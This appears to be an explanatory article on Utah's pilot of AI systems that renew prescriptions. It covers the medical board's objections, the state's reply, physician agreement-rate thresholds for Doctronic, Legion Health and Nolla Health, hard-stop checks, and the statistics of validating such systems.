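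### Is a renewal a low-risk decision?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each renewal requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for years.

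The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It invited the board to examine the agreement rates as they came in.

This is a good answer for the first phase, but the main objection is to what comes later. The American College of Physicians acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals for now, but it opposed letting an AI system approve them without a physician's review and accountability at the time of approval. No agreement rate would fully answer that objection, because it is partly about who is responsible for the decision. The state has partly addressed this by keeping a licensed physician's name on every prescription and preserving patients' right to sue.

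The office's memorandum gives a stronger defence of the pilot, which is that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's description. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs without earlier records, and most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. Delay can also cause harm, because patients who run out of a drug may stop taking it. If the alternative to the system is a hurried approval or no drug at all, a careful reassessment is too high a standard to judge it by.

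The memorandum also acknowledges that a full record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their records, partly because the approved list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's safeguards for three drugs that were on the list. It calls for current laboratory values before the system renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone.

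Much of the dispute is therefore about how much a prescriber needs to know before renewing a drug, which has no settled standard. Collecting more agreement rates won't settle it, since a doctor who thinks a recent blood test is unnecessary will agree with the system more often. Rules for individual drugs, like the one for chlorthalidone, address the question more directly. Once the state has decided that a drug needs a test, a renewal without one is an error, whichever doctor reviews it.

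The pilot may also be slow to detect harm. About three months in, the office said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But the doctor who first prescribed a drug gets no alert when the system renews it, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although the renewal appears in the Surescripts data. If a patient's kidneys slowly fail, a doctor who doesn't know about the renewal may not connect the two. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits at that point, so it couldn't weigh any harm against the number of patients who avoided running out of their drugs.

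### Setting a pass mark

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has left Utah to decide whose answers count as the reference and how closely a system must match them. In January the FDA declined to comment, saying the program was outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reports. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

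Utah's later agreements are stricter than the one with Doctronic. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with it on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. At Doctronic's agreement rate of 91%, there would be about 22 disagreements in the first 250 requests. The comparison is rough, because Legion handles a narrower range of drugs and may count agreement differently.

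A high pass mark doesn't necessarily make a test demanding. If doctors would approve 99% of the requests anyway, a program that approved everything would probably pass the first stage. If two doctors differ on 12% of requests, as the estimate from Doctronic's figures suggests, even a competent doctor would fail it. A company could then reach 98% only by using easier requests, using reviewers who tend to go along with the system, or escalating more cases, if the state counts agreement only on the renewals.

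The requirements for Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne creams and gels, address some of these problems. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription, according to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To advance, the system must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy that rule out automatic treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board will oversee the reviews. If the two physicians record their decisions before they confer, the state can also measure how often they disagree.

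HealthDay reports that the first stage covers only 100 patients. Even if no serious errors are found among them, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. That may be tolerable when the likely harm is red or peeling skin, but it would not be for blood thinners.

Scoring hard stops separately is the most useful of these rules, because it prevents hundreds of easy approvals from hiding a dangerous one. The state could also test a system on 250 invented requests that each contain a reason to refuse. If the system caught the problem in every request, it would probably miss no more than 1.2% of such problems. If one real request in 100 contained a similar problem, at most about one request in 8,400 would lead to a dangerous renewal of this kind. Supporting the same limit with ordinary requests would take about 25,000 error-free cases.

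The result would hold only if the invented problems resembled the real ones. The test also could not cover a danger that appears only in a record the system never opens. Doctors will miss some of the problems too, so they should answer the same 250 requests without seeing the system's decisions.
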